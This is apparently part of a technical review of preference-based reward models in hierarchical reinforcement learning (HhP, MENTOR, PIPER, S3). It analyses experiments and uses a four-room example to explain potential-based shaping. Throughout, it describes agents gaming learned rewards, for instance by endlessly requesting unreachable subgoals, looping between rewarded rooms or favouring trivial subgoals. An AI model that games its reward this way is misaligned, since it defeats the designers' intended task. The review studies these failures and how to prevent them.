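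The reward model's score partly depends on the low-level policy, because PIPER's labels reflect what that policy could do when the labels were made. A reward model trained on old labels will produce outdated scores.

Rescoring would be enough if the scores were exact advantages for the current low-level policy. Every state would then have a value of 0 under the best policy, so a wrong end state would do no harm. But the labels and scores would have to be updated as the low-level policy changed.

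Stale end states are a smaller problem in MENTOR because its low-level policy continues until it reaches the subgoal or the episode ends. Every successful attempt ends at the subgoal, whichever version of the low-level policy made it, so only the end states of failed attempts go stale. PIPER stops each attempt after a fixed number of steps, between 7 and 15 depending on the task, so the end state also depends on how quickly the low-level policy moves.

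PIPER could borrow Levy and colleagues' way of relabelling subgoals. In an old record where the high-level policy chose subgoal B but the agent ended in state A, A would replace B as the subgoal. The reward model could then score A, and the high-level policy would no longer learn from that record that choosing B achieves nothing.

Singh and colleagues support their claim by showing that PIPER succeeds more often than both Levy and colleagues' method and a plain two-level agent. But PIPER differs from both in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much non-stationarity remains. A more direct test would be to discard old high-level records during training. If those records were harmless after rescoring, discarding them should only slow PIPER down.

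*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024), which cites PIPER, borrows direct preference optimization from language-model training. This technique trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A high-level policy trained this way would have no learned rewards to keep up to date, although comparisons of old attempts could still become outdated.

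### HhP's results and a second group's test

Bougie tested HhP on grid mazes, robot-arm tasks and Atari games with sparse reward, and averaged the results over ten runs. The thesis presents the labels as human preferences, but the main experiments assume a judge who always gives the best answer, so their results aren't evidence of how well the method works with ordinary human labels. Bougie also tested the effect of mistakes by randomly replacing some answers with worse ones.

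| Condition | Score in Montezuma's Revenge | Success in Fetch Pick & Place |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels, subgoals found through curiosity | 19,914 | 97% |
| 5% wrong labels | 18,657 | 94% |
| 10% wrong labels | 16,569 | 79% |
| 20% wrong labels | 15,028 | 76% |
| Randomly discovered subgoals | 12,698 | 39% |

When one in five labels was wrong, HhP lost about a quarter of its score in Montezuma's Revenge. A poor list of subgoals did more damage, which makes sense because a judge can only choose among the candidates it is given. Human labelers' mistakes may do more harm than these random ones, since people may repeat the same mistake, and extra labels wouldn't average that out.

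HhP did much better in Montezuma's Revenge than a single-level agent with curiosity and no preferences. Bougie lists the single-level agent's score as 8,152. In Gravitar, another Atari game, the single-level agent did better, scoring 3,906 to HhP's 3,100.

Bougie also trained versions of HhP without preferences or without curiosity. With curiosity alone, the agent learned faster at first but then struggled to choose the next subgoal. With preferences alone, it made larger gains but needed more experience than the full system to reach a similar score.

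HhP solved the grid mazes with fewer than 200 labels and used 156 on average in Fetch Pick & Place. For the Atari games, Bougie allowed 3,000, and doubling that made almost no difference. None of the ablations changed the 0.7 and 0.3 weights or removed the environment reward, so they don't show whether adding the score to that reward works better than replacing it.

A second group, Zhou and colleagues, had less success with HhP. They used it as a baseline for MENTOR and had difficulty getting it to converge. Even with hindsight goal relabelling added at the low level, HhP did worse in FetchPush than HER, a standard method built on the same relabelling, and its benefits were unclear in two other tasks. Bougie had reported results on a version of FetchPush in which the agent saw images, while Zhou and colleagues gave it the positions and movements of the arm and block as numbers. Because of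 this difference, and because they were testing a competitor to their own system, their result is a reason for caution about HhP but doesn't settle how well it works.

### How many episodes MENTOR's labels saved

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of labels in each batch and the number of episodes between batches, and recorded how long MENTOR took to reach 100% success. They ran each combination with five random seeds and episodes of 100 steps, but don't name the task. Scripts generated all the labels in their experiments except those that human annotators provided for a comparison between the two.

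| Labels per batch | Every 25 episodes | Every 50 episodes | Every 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1565 ± 128 | 1765 ± 268 | 1820 ± 261 |
| 25 | 1455 ± 165 | 1770 ± 108 | 1683 ± 203 |
| 50 | 1406 ± 55 | 1735 ± 253 | 1760 ± 277 |

Without labels, MENTOR took 3522 ± 1441 episodes. With 10 labels every 100 episodes, or about 180 in all, it took 1820 episodes, 48% fewer. With 50 labels every 25 episodes, the largest amount tested, it took 1406. That required about 2,800 labels, more than 15 times as many, to cut only another 414 episodes.

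Collecting labels more often may matter more than collecting more at a time. With 10 labels every 25 episodes, MENTOR finished training in 1,565 episodes and used about 630 labels. With 50 labels every 100 episodes, it took 1,760 episodes and used about 880 labels. This would fit the idea that a reward model is most useful when its labels cover the subgoals the policy is currently choosing, but the spread between runs is large enough that the difference could be chance.

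The first 180 labels save many episodes, but the estimate of how many is imprecise. The average without labels comes from only five widely scattered runs, so it is uncertain by about 640 episodes if the ± figures are standard deviations (the caption calls them variances).

It is also unclear what reward the high-level policy was trained on when there were no labels. If the program otherwise followed MENTOR's published algorithm, the reward model kept its random starting weights, and the environment reward was still missing from high-level learning. The comparison would then show only that a trained reward model is better than an untrained one, while a designer would need to know whether learned scores are better than the environment reward.

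Zhou and colleagues tested human labels with one random seed on FetchPush and one on Four Rooms. The agents learned about as fast as with scripted labels and clearly faster than with no labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that scripted labels can replace human ones in their other experiments, but one run per task is weak evidence for that. In Four Rooms, the start and goal never change, so the success rate can jump from 0 to 100% within a run, and that jump might come much earlier or later with another seed.

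Across all six tasks, MENTOR learned faster and more consistently than HER, PEBBLE and a method based on learned distances. Much of this advantage may come from parts other than the labels, since MENTOR also limits the distance to each subgoal and trains two low-level policies. One explores with a curiosity bonus, and the other learns from the same experience without the bonus. Removing the high-level components, including human feedback, made learning slower and less stable in FetchPush and FetchPickAndPlace.

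Zhou and colleagues also write that the low-level policy completes tasks independently during testing, so errors in the reward model don't affect final performance. If this means that the low-level policy receives the final goal directly, the high-level policy serves mainly as a training schedule. The success rates would then show how well the high-level policy's subgoals taught the low-level policy to reach distant goals, but they would be much weaker evidence of how well the high-level policy could plan a route when the task requires one.

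### What PIPER adds to a plain hierarchy

Singh and colleagues tested PIPER with simulated robot arms on five tasks: moving through a maze, picking up and placing a block, pushing a block, fitting a hollow block over a post, and opening a microwave in a kitchen. Each episode allowed about 7 to 15 high-level decisions. PIPER succeeded more than 50% of the time on difficult tasks where most other methods made little progress. The results are averages over five seeds, and the program supplied all of PIPER's labels.

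In every task except the maze, the low-level policy also learned to imitate a single human demonstration. The same assumption applied to the methods compared with PIPER, so it doesn't explain PIPER's lead, but the success rates don't show what PIPER could do from sparse reward alone.

Two of the comparisons help separate the effect of the reward model from that of the hierarchy. PIPER did much better than a single-level agent whose reward model was trained on the same kind of program-generated labels, with hindsight relabelling of goals and a slowly updated copy of the model. It also did much better than a two-level agent with no reward model. These results suggest that the combination matters. The second comparison isolates the reward model less well, because PIPER also encourages subgoals that the low-level policy can reach. Without this encouragement, PIPER was much worse at pushing and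 at picking and placing, but only slightly worse in the other three tasks, where the learned reward probably accounts for more of the gain.

RAPS, which uses hand-designed low-level skills, did better than PIPER and every other method in the maze but made no progress in the other tasks. A single-level agent with a detailed hand-written reward also beat PIPER on the easier tasks, but it did worse on the harder ones and failed completely in the kitchen.

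Another baseline, PEBBLE-Dense, solved none of the tasks. Singh and colleagues say in the text that it uses actual human preferences, but in a figure caption they say it is based on dense rewards, which are given at every step. If people did provide the labels, this would be the only test in their comparisons that used human judgments, and its agent had no high-level policy.

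## Keeping preferred subgoals within reach

HhP, MENTOR and PIPER all reward the high-level policy with the learned score of the subgoal it selects, whether or not the robot reaches it. The high-level policy can therefore get reward by selecting a high-scoring subgoal that the robot never reaches, a problem that single-level agents don't have.

### Reward for requests that always fail

In the four-room example, the low-level policy can't get from A to D in one attempt, but D has the highest score, 1.0. If the designer adds the score to the environment reward with a weight of 1, each failed request for D pays 1.0 and leaves the robot in A, where the policy can make the same request again. Doing this for ever is worth

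1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The direct route earns the scores of B, C and D, plus the environment reward of 1 at the end:

0.4 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × (1.0 + 1) = 2.65

The best high-level policy therefore never leaves A. Short episodes don't prevent this, since three failed requests are already worth 2.71.

A smaller bonus helps, since the direct route becomes the better choice once the weight on the score drops below about 0.1. HhP's weight works out to 0.43, which is too high here. Before any rescaling, its formula gives 3.0 for endlessly requesting D and 1.12 for the direct route. MENTOR and PIPER have no environment reward to weigh against the score.

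The fault also depends on the additive constant that comparisons don't determine. Subtracting 1.2 from every score leaves the model's label predictions unchanged, but each failed request for D now earns −0.2. Endless failure is then worth −2, and the direct route is worth −0.60, including the environment reward. The subtraction changes the ranking only because reaching D ends the episode. If every episode had the same number of decisions, it would lower every policy's return by the same amount.

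In MENTOR, a request for an unreachable subgoal uses up the whole episode, so the agent is rewarded for it only once. That may not be enough protection, because the high-level records that Zhou and colleagues describe don't mark the end of an episode. If the learning algorithm adds the discounted value of the end state as usual, its estimated value for requesting D in A still climbs towards 10.

MENTOR and PIPER keep the score on the named subgoal and add a measure of how hard that subgoal is to reach. An alternative is to score the state the robot reached. Naming D from A then earns A's score of 0, and naming B earns 0.4 if the robot gets there. But early in training, when the robot can't yet find the doorway, naming B also earns 0, so the reward no longer separates a good choice carried out badly from a bad choice. That separation was a large part of the reward model's appeal. The reward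 also depends on the low-level policy again, and the robot can still collect scores by walking back and forth between rooms it can reach.

Keeping subgoals within reach is probably necessary with human judges. Zhou and colleagues suspect that people prefer subgoals close to the final goal and find it hard to match a subgoal to what the low-level policy can do. A model trained on their labels may give its top score to the final goal itself. The high-level policy would then soon select little else, and the low-level policy would get tasks too hard to learn from. Zhou and colleagues raise this as a possibility and did not run an experiment on people's choices. Most of their own labels came from a distance-based script that favours subgoals close to the final goal by design.

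### MENTOR's moving limit

To limit how far away a subgoal may be, MENTOR needs a measure of distance. Straight-line distance is misleading in Four Rooms, so the program trains a network, d, to estimate the number of steps between two states as a fraction of the episode length L. It draws pairs of states from recent episodes and minimizes the average of

½ × [(d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − |i − j| / L)² + m × (d(sᵢ, g) − 1)²]

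Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the states at steps i and j, g is the subgoal, and m is 1 if the robot failed to reach g and 0 if it succeeded. Two states 30 steps apart in a 100-step episode have a target distance of 0.3. A missed subgoal has a target distance of 1, the largest the network can output. Without the second term, the network would learn only from places the robot has visited and might predict that an unvisited place is nearby.

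These distances depend on the low-level policy's ability as well as the map. If the robot wanders for 60 steps before it finds the doorway, the distance to the next room is 0.6. Once it learns to walk straight there, the distance shrinks, even though the map hasn't changed.

The high-level policy then learns from

net reward = score − w × max(d − k, 0)

where k is the limit and w is the penalty weight. Suppose k is 0.4 and w is 2. D is at a distance of 1 from A, because every attempt to reach it has failed, so naming D nets 1.0 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. B is at a distance of 0.3, inside the limit, so naming it nets the full 0.4. Naming C from A also fails every time and nets 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. The high-level policy now does best to name B.

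The program adjusts w as it trains. After each update of the high-level policy, it changes w to reduce the average of

−w × (d − k)

and never lets w fall below 0. The weight therefore rises when the subgoals are on average further away than k and falls when they are closer. This enforces the limit only on average. Six requests for B and one for D have an average distance of exactly 0.4, so they leave w unchanged, although the request for D still incurs its penalty.

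The limit, k, starts at 0.05. The program regularly tests the low-level policy on subgoals chosen by the high-level policy. If the low-level policy reaches at least 60% of them, k rises by 0.05, and if it reaches fewer than 30%, k falls by 0.05. Getting to 0.4 takes seven more rises than falls. This curriculum trains the low-level policy on nearby subgoals first, but the standard for moving on is fairly loose, since k can rise while the policy still misses 40% of the subgoals.

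### What happened without the limit or with a fixed weight

Zhou and colleagues plotted the subgoals that the high-level policy chose in Four Rooms during training. With the limit, the subgoals moved room by room from the start to the goal. Without it, the high-level policy soon chose mostly subgoals in the goal's room, before the low-level policy could get there. In FetchPush and FetchPickAndPlace, subgoals chosen without the limit varied in difficulty with no clear pattern, and the low-level policy learned more slowly.

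In FetchPickAndPlace tests with five random seeds, the automatic weight worked better than fixed weights of 0.5, 5 and 20. With 0.5 and 5, the limit k rose steadily but slowly. With 20, the agent learned faster, but training was unstable and sensitive to the size of the steps in k. The automatic weight raised k quickly and steadily.

The formula accounts for two of these results. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty cannot exceed 0.5, so a hopeless subgoal with a score of 1.0 nets at least 0.5, more than B's 0.4. With a weight of 20, a 0.05 step in k changes the penalty on a subgoal beyond the limit by up to 1.0, the entire range of the reward model's scores. The slow learning at a weight of 5 is harder to explain this way, because that weight is easily large enough to rule out D in the example.

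### PIPER's value term

PIPER has no explicit limit. It uses the low-level policy's own estimate of how well it will do, which the agent learns anyway. Singh and colleagues give the low-level policy a reward of −1 for every step it spends away from its subgoal and 0 once it is there. The value V(s, g), the return it expects when it starts in state s and pursues subgoal g, is therefore close to 0 for an easy subgoal and well below 0 for a hopeless one. The program that generates PIPER's labels adds this value to its success check:

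total = r + α × V(s, g)

where r is the result of that check, 0 for success and −1 for failure.

Singh and colleagues derive the sum by imagining a reference policy that chooses each subgoal with a probability proportional to exp((α/β) × V), and so favours the ones the low-level policy can reach. They penalize the high-level policy for departing from it, using β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this penalty chooses subgoals with a probability proportional to exp(total / β). (That is exact for a single decision. Over several decisions, the formula would also need the value of where each subgoal leads.)

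The program uses this total only to decide which of two sequences of subgoals to mark as preferred, not as a reward for the high-level policy. Suppose each attempt lasts seven steps and walking to an adjacent room takes four. Ignoring the discount, V is −4 for an adjacent room and −7 for one out of reach. Starting from A, one sequence is D, D, D and the other is B, C, B. If the goal is D, neither sequence reaches it, so both score −3 on the success check and would tie on that alone. Adding V with α at 0.0001 brings the first total to −3.0021 and the second to −3.0012, so the program marks the second as preferred, which is the one the robot could carry out.

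Singh and colleagues set α to 0.0001 for the pushing, pick-and-place and hollow-block tasks, 0.00001 for the maze, and 0.000001 for the kitchen. At these settings the value term can do little more than break ties, because summed values would have to differ by at least 10,000 to cancel one success. Because a label records only which total was higher, weights of 0.0001 and 0.000001 should produce the same label when two sequences tie on the success check.

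Singh and colleagues found that performance suffered when α was too small, which they attribute to losing the benefit of the value term, and when it was too large, which led to what they call degenerate solutions. The harm from a large α is expected, but the harm from a small α is puzzling because it doesn't follow from the labelling rule, unless the smallest weights were 0 or so close to it that rounding errors decided the ties. Perhaps the value term also affects the high-level policy in another way, such as by being added directly to its reward.

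The team's later system, DIPPER, starts from a constraint. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* requires the low-level policy to do as well on the chosen subgoals as any low-level policy could. Relaxing the constraint turns it into a term in the high-level objective:

λ × (V(s, g) − V*(s, g))

where V* is the best value any low-level policy could achieve for that subgoal. The term is 0 when the low-level policy has nothing left to learn and negative otherwise. This targets a different problem from PIPER's term. If no low-level policy could walk from A to D in one attempt, V and V* are equal and naming D costs nothing, although it will never work. V alone does penalize D, which may make it the safer choice when some subgoals are physically out of reach.

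### When easy subgoals win

Too much weight on feasibility causes the opposite problem, and the high-level policy favours subgoals because they are easy. Suppose the robot is in C and the doorway to D is awkward, so reaching D takes six steps and going back to B takes two. With α at 0.0001, D is clearly better, since it reaches the goal. With α at 0.5, naming D totals 0 − 3 = −3 and naming B totals −1 − 1 = −2, so the labels favour moving away from the goal. If the policy could name the robot's current position, that would be the easiest subgoal. The low-level policy would succeed every time by doing nothing, so the high-level policy would no longer contribute to the task.

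MENTOR's penalty is less prone to this because it is 0 within the limit. A subgoal at a distance of 0.1 has no advantage over one at 0.4, so the choice between them depends on the learned score. Without the limit, the penalty would always pull the policy towards the nearest subgoal.

The policy can still get stuck on an easy subgoal after k has risen. Zhou and colleagues describe how, in Four Rooms, the policy may settle on a subgoal at the lower left and never try the better ones that come within the limit. This is one reason MENTOR includes an entropy term.

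### Reachable or predictable

An agent may be able to reach a subgoal, but not reliably. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) gives the example of a robot that could squeeze through a narrow doorway or walk to a nearby hallway junction. It can reach both, but only the junction reliably. The paper's method, Stable Subgoal Selection, penalizes uncertainty about where a subgoal will lead. The method uses no preference labels, so it tests the constraint without a learned preference score.

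The method trains a network on records of the starting state, the subgoal and the state c steps later. For each new state and subgoal, the network predicts a mixture of several possible outcomes, each with its own probability, centre and spread. The penalty is β times the total variance of this prediction, which includes both the spread around each outcome and the distance between them. Suppose the robot gets stuck at position 0 half the time and gets through to position 1 the other half, with a variance of 0.01 around each. The total variance is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. If it always ends up near the junction at 0.5, with the same small spread, the variance is only 0.01. A network that predicted a single average would put the robot at 0.5 in both cases. (The high-level reward is the environment reward plus the change in this penalty between decisions, a potential-based form.)

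A penalty on variance doesn't discourage subgoals that fail every time, though. When D is the named subgoal, a robot in A always stays in A, so the outcome is perfectly predictable and the penalty is close to 0. Adding this penalty to a learned score for the named subgoal would not stop the agent from requesting D endlessly.

| Subgoal | MENTOR's penalty | PIPER's value term | Uncertainty penalty |
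|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached | Large | Lowest value | Almost none |
| Reached half the time | Depends on k | Middling value | Large |
| Always reached, no progress | None if within k | Highest value | Almost none |

Srivastava and Jerath tested their method on three tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, running each for five million steps with five seeds. They built it on HRAC, an earlier method that restricts subgoals to states within a set number of steps, so comparing the two shows roughly how much predictability adds beyond reachability. In Ant Fall, where the robot must push a block into a gap and cross it, the new method succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 6% for HIRO and 0% for HRAC. In Ant Maze, which is mostly walking, the new method and HRAC both succeeded 83% of the time.

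In Ant Push, where a wrong push can permanently block the way, the results don't support the small lead Srivastava and Jerath claim, a 19% success rate against HRAC's 18% and HIRO's 13%. HRAC's standard error is also 18 points, which with five runs can happen only if one run succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never did. The evidence for constraining uncertainty therefore comes mainly from Ant Fall, where a slightly misplaced block ruins the attempt.

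The length of an attempt, c, also matters because small errors add up. Srivastava and Jerath tried values of c from 5 to 100 in Ant Maze and found that the robot finished soonest at 10. Training became unstable at 50 and above.

Srivastava and Jerath's penalty could also reward standing still, because that behaviour is highly predictable. In plots from Ant Push, the predicted end states moved closer to the named subgoal during training and did not collapse around the robot's starting position. The environment reward still favoured progress, and they kept β small enough that the penalty would not override it. A system that replaced the environment reward with learned scores would have to rely on those scores to keep the robot moving.

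## When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Keeping subgoals reachable stops a high-level policy from earning reward by requesting subgoals that the agent fails to reach, but the policy can still earn reward for subgoals that the agent reaches without getting closer to finishing the task.

In the four-room example, suppose the designer pays a room's score only when the robot reaches the room it was told to reach. The scores are still 0 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.7 for C and 1.0 for D, which is the right order. The robot can go from A to B and C, then walk back and forth between B and C for ever:

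0.4 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.729 × 0.7 + … = (0.4 + 0.63) / (1 − 0.81) = 5.42

The direct route earns 2.65, including the environment reward of 1 for reaching D. The best policy avoids D because entering it ends the episode and stops the bonuses.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra reward while it learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the reward seemed reasonable at first, but the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect it repeatedly.

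### The constant that labels leave open

As with requests that always fail, the outcome depends on the constant added to every score, which preference labels can't determine. Subtracting 0.5 from every score lowers the loop's discounted return by 5, since the loop loses 0.5 at every decision. The direct route ends after three decisions, so its return falls by only 1.355. It now has the higher return, 1.30 compared with 0.42 for the loop.

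In this example, subtracting any amount between about 0.38 and 0.98 makes the direct route best. The robot loops if the amount is smaller, but if it is larger, even the direct route has a negative return, and the best policy is to name unreachable rooms because a failed attempt earns 0.

A designer who knew the rooms could choose a number in that range, but the range also depends on the environment reward. With 0.4 subtracted, the direct route totals 1.57 and the loop totals 1.42. If the reward for reaching D were 0.5 instead of 1, the direct route would total 1.16, less than the loop's 1.42.

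### Paying for the change in score

The potential-based bonus described earlier avoids this guesswork. With the score written as a potential, Φ, it is

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′. The theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 says that it leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the environment reward is and wherever the actions lead. The potential can be any bounded function, including a badly wrong one.

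Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the proof in a few lines. Over a run of T decisions, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens with every later state except the last, so the sum collapses to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ^T shrinks to 0, and so does the first term. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy starts in the same state, so the bonus changes all their returns by the same amount and can't alter their ranking.

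The example has to end when the robot reaches D, so the designer sets D's potential to 0, whatever score the model gives it.

| Move | Environment reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| C back to B | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| C to D | 1 | −0.70 | 0.30 |

The direct route is worth 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.23 + 0.81 × 0.30 = 0.81, the same as without a bonus. The loop is worth 0 because the robot receives a penalty each time it returns to B.

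The unknown constant no longer matters either. Subtracting 0.5 from the scores of A, B and C raises the direct route to 1.31 and the loop to 0.50, so the gap is still 0.81. The robot also gains nothing by staying in A and naming D forever, since the bonus depends on where the robot is, and it never leaves A.

The most helpful potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the example, these values are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. The total reward for each decision then equals its advantage (discussed earlier in connection with regret), so the high-level policy can choose well without looking ahead.

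Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other added reward leaves the best policy unchanged for every possible set of transitions. Jenner and colleagues show that this holds even when the designer knows that some moves are impossible, provided that different actions could lead to the different states that remain possible.

A bonus that isn't in potential form can still leave a particular task's best policy unchanged. The scores minus 0.5 weren't in potential form, but the direct route was still best. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that any non-trivial environment allows harmless bonuses outside the potential forms used in earlier methods. The potential form is useful because a designer can rely on it without first working out the best policy.

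### How an episode ends

When an episode ends after T decisions, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) doesn't shrink to 0, so it rewards the agent for finishing in a state with a high potential. This may do little harm if there is only one final state. But suppose C has a second exit, to a room E that ends the episode with no environment reward. If the model mistakenly gives E a score of 2.5 and the designer uses the scores of final rooms as their potentials, moving from C to D earns 1 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.2 and moving to E earns 2.25 − 0.7 = 1.55, so the robot should go to E. If both rooms have a potential of 0, the totals are 0.3 for D and −0.7 for E, so the robot should go to D.

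Grześ showed in 2017 that, in tasks with finite episodes, every final state needs a potential of 0 to guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. A time limit creates the same problem, because an agent could earn extra reward by being in a high-scoring room when the episode stops. The designer can set the potential to 0 at that moment too, or have the learning algorithm treat the stop as an interruption and still count the value of the agent's last state.

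A final potential of 0 makes the last move look worse than it is. If the designer doubled the scores in the example, C's potential would be 1.4, and reaching D would earn 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, while failing to leave C would earn only −0.14. Going to D is still best in the long run, because the agent loses another 0.14 each time it fails to leave C, but early in training it may learn to avoid D.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) guards against this by keeping the largest potential below the reward for reaching the goal. The goal reward is 1, and the model's score passes through a function that limits the potential to between 0 and 0.9.

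### Decisions that last many steps

The example discounts once per high-level decision. If the designer discounts every basic step instead and a decision lasts τ steps, the value of its end state counts for γ^τ, and the bonus has to match:

bonus = γ^τ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This follows from the same cancellation. If an attempt goes from s to s′ in τ basic steps, the discounted sum of the ordinary bonuses on those steps is γ^τ Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over several attempts, the intermediate terms cancel as before, because each attempt starts in the state where the previous one ended, and that state's potential has the same discount in both sums.

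The exact form also gives a larger bonus for arriving sooner. At γ = 0.99, reaching B from A earns a bonus of 0.36 if it takes 10 steps and 0.22 if it takes 60.

If the designer uses γ in place of γ^τ, each decision adds an extra (γ − γ^τ)Φ(s′). This rewards the agent for arriving in a high-scoring room, which is what made the loop profitable originally. Suppose every move takes ten steps, γ is 0.99, and the designer triples the scores to 0 for A, 1.2 for B and 2.1 for C, with D's potential at 0. Tripling a potential should not change which policy is best. The direct route is worth 0.75 and the loop 0 with the correct bonus, but with plain γ they are worth 1.01 and 1.46.

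The bonus must discount the end state's potential exactly as the learning algorithm discounts that state's value. A single factor of γ is therefore correct when the high-level policy discounts once per decision.

### When the score belongs to a subgoal

The high-level policy acts by choosing subgoals, so the scores in HhP, MENTOR and PIPER apply to actions, while the potentials in the theorem apply to states.

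Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on actions as well as states. Their bonus is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The sum still collapses, but to −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent chooses. An agent that learns from this bonus therefore learns the true value of each action minus that action's potential, and it must add the potential back before it compares actions.

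In the example, suppose the robot is in C, the potential of each choice is the score of the room chosen, and the agent has learned the correct values for the best policy with the bonus included.

| Room named in C | True value | Potential | Value learned with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fails) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the agent picks the highest number in the last column, it chooses A, the room with the lowest score. Adding the potentials back restores the correct choice, D.

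In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to remove this extra step. They wanted to turn any advice, such as a reward for moving right, into a potential. Their method trains a second value function whose changes from one step to the next come to equal the advice. They argued that an agent whose potentials all start at 0 never needs to add anything back.

Behboudian and colleagues show that adding back the starting potential is correct only for the agent's first decision. Each later decision requires adding back the current potential instead. The problem is also clear without the algebra, because once the second value function has converged, the bonus equals the original advice. The agent then receives the same reward that the method was supposed to keep from changing the best policy.

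Behboudian and colleagues tested the 2015 method on a two-by-two grid, where the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the method failed to settle on the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. An agent that added back the current potential did find the best policy, but when the advice was good, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice keeps pushing the potential further below zero, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one its earlier bonuses used, which discourages the recommended moves. Their own remedy keeps the advice separate from the reward and fades it out.

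For a high-level policy, the simplest solution is to score the state in which an attempt ends. The agent then needs no correction when choosing subgoals, but, as described earlier, the bonus doesn't distinguish a good subgoal carried out badly from a hopeless one.

### Srivastava and Jerath's uncertainty penalty

Srivastava and Jerath penalize unpredictable subgoals by defining the potential of a state and subgoal as −β times the variance of the predicted outcome. Their formula for the high-level reward uses the action form of shaping, which compares the potential of the next state and subgoal with that of the current state and subgoal.

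An agent trained with that formula learns each subgoal's value minus its potential. Since the potential is −β times the variance, subtracting it adds β times the variance. In the earlier example of a robot that could head for a doorway or a junction, setting β to 1 would add the full variance, which is 0.26 for the doorway and 0.01 for the junction. Without a correction, the agent would lean towards the less predictable subgoal, which the penalty is meant to discourage.

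The published algorithm instead subtracts the potential of the previous attempt from that of the attempt that has just finished, so the stored record for each subgoal includes that subgoal's own penalty. This points the agent in the intended direction.

However, the algorithm leaves out the discount and doesn't set the potential to 0 at the end of an episode, so the penalties don't cancel completely. If γ were 0.99 per decision, about 1% of each penalty would remain, along with the whole penalty for the last attempt. This may be too little to matter in practice, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

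An exact version could only help the agent find the best policy sooner, not make that policy more cautious. The method's large lead in Ant Fall would then have to come from faster learning, in a task where the environment reward already favours reliable subgoals.

Jenner and colleagues list a 2015 method by Gao and Toni as an earlier successful use of potential-based shaping in hierarchical reinforcement learning.

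### Potentials that change during training

A reward model's scores change with every batch of labels. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the bonus uses each state's score at the moment the agent arrived there:

bonus = γΦ(s′, on arrival at s′) − Φ(s, on arrival at s)

The amount added to the agent's reward when it enters B then equals the amount subtracted when it leaves, even if the model has changed in between.

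Stored experience can break this guarantee if scores change between records. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent records a move from A to B while B's score is 0.2, then a move from B to C after B's score has risen to 0.4. The first bonus includes 0.9 × 0.2 for reaching B, but the second subtracts 0.4 for leaving it. After discounting, the total return for the route through B is 0.18 too low.

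Müller and Kudenko avoid the mismatch by recalculating every stored bonus whenever they retrain the model, so that all the records use the same potential. MENTOR similarly rewrites its stored rewards. The agent must still update its value estimates, because raising B's potential by 0.2 lowers the correct estimate for B by 0.2.

The theorem holds regardless of which states the high-level actions lead to, so for any given version of the low-level policy, the best high-level policy is the same with and without the bonus. As the low-level policy improves, the best high-level policy may change, but it changes in the same way in both cases.

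Stale end states are still a problem. An old record of failing to get from A to B gives a bonus of 0, while a fresh attempt would now earn 0.36. Rescoring the record with the latest model doesn't change that. Neither does rewriting its subgoal, as HIRO and Levy and colleagues do, because a bonus based on the end state doesn't depend on the subgoal.

### Paying for a milestone once

A simpler way to stop the loop is to give the bonus for each room only the first time the robot enters it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, point out that such a bonus can't accumulate through repeat visits, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

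Suppose B has a side door to a storeroom, and the model gives the storeroom a score of 0.5. From B, going straight to C and D earns 0.7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5. Going into the storeroom and back before heading to C and D earns 0.5 + 0.81 × 2.5 = 2.525, so the best policy now includes the detour. The discounted environment reward from room A falls from 0.81 to 0.66. Any storeroom score above 0.475 has this effect. The agent also needs to know which rooms it has already visited, or the same move will seem to earn different rewards at random.

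Wang and colleagues had a language model write bonuses as computer code for agents in small grid worlds. The code could store what had happened in an episode, so it could reward a milestone only once. Bonuses that accumulated were still one of the two most common faults they found, along with code based on wrong assumptions about the task's data or actions.

In their results, bonuses raised the success rate in one task and lowered it in another. In a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, the rate rose from 2.3% without a bonus to 97.6% after the model revised its code in response to training results. In a task with lava to avoid, the rate was 64% without a bonus, 38% with the first version of the code and 54% after revision, though these rates varied widely across the ten runs. The code was not based on human preference labels.

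A designer can make the potential depend on which milestones the agent has passed, as Molinghen and Lenaerts did with the rewards in their laser-crossing experiment.

### Learning the potential from comparisons

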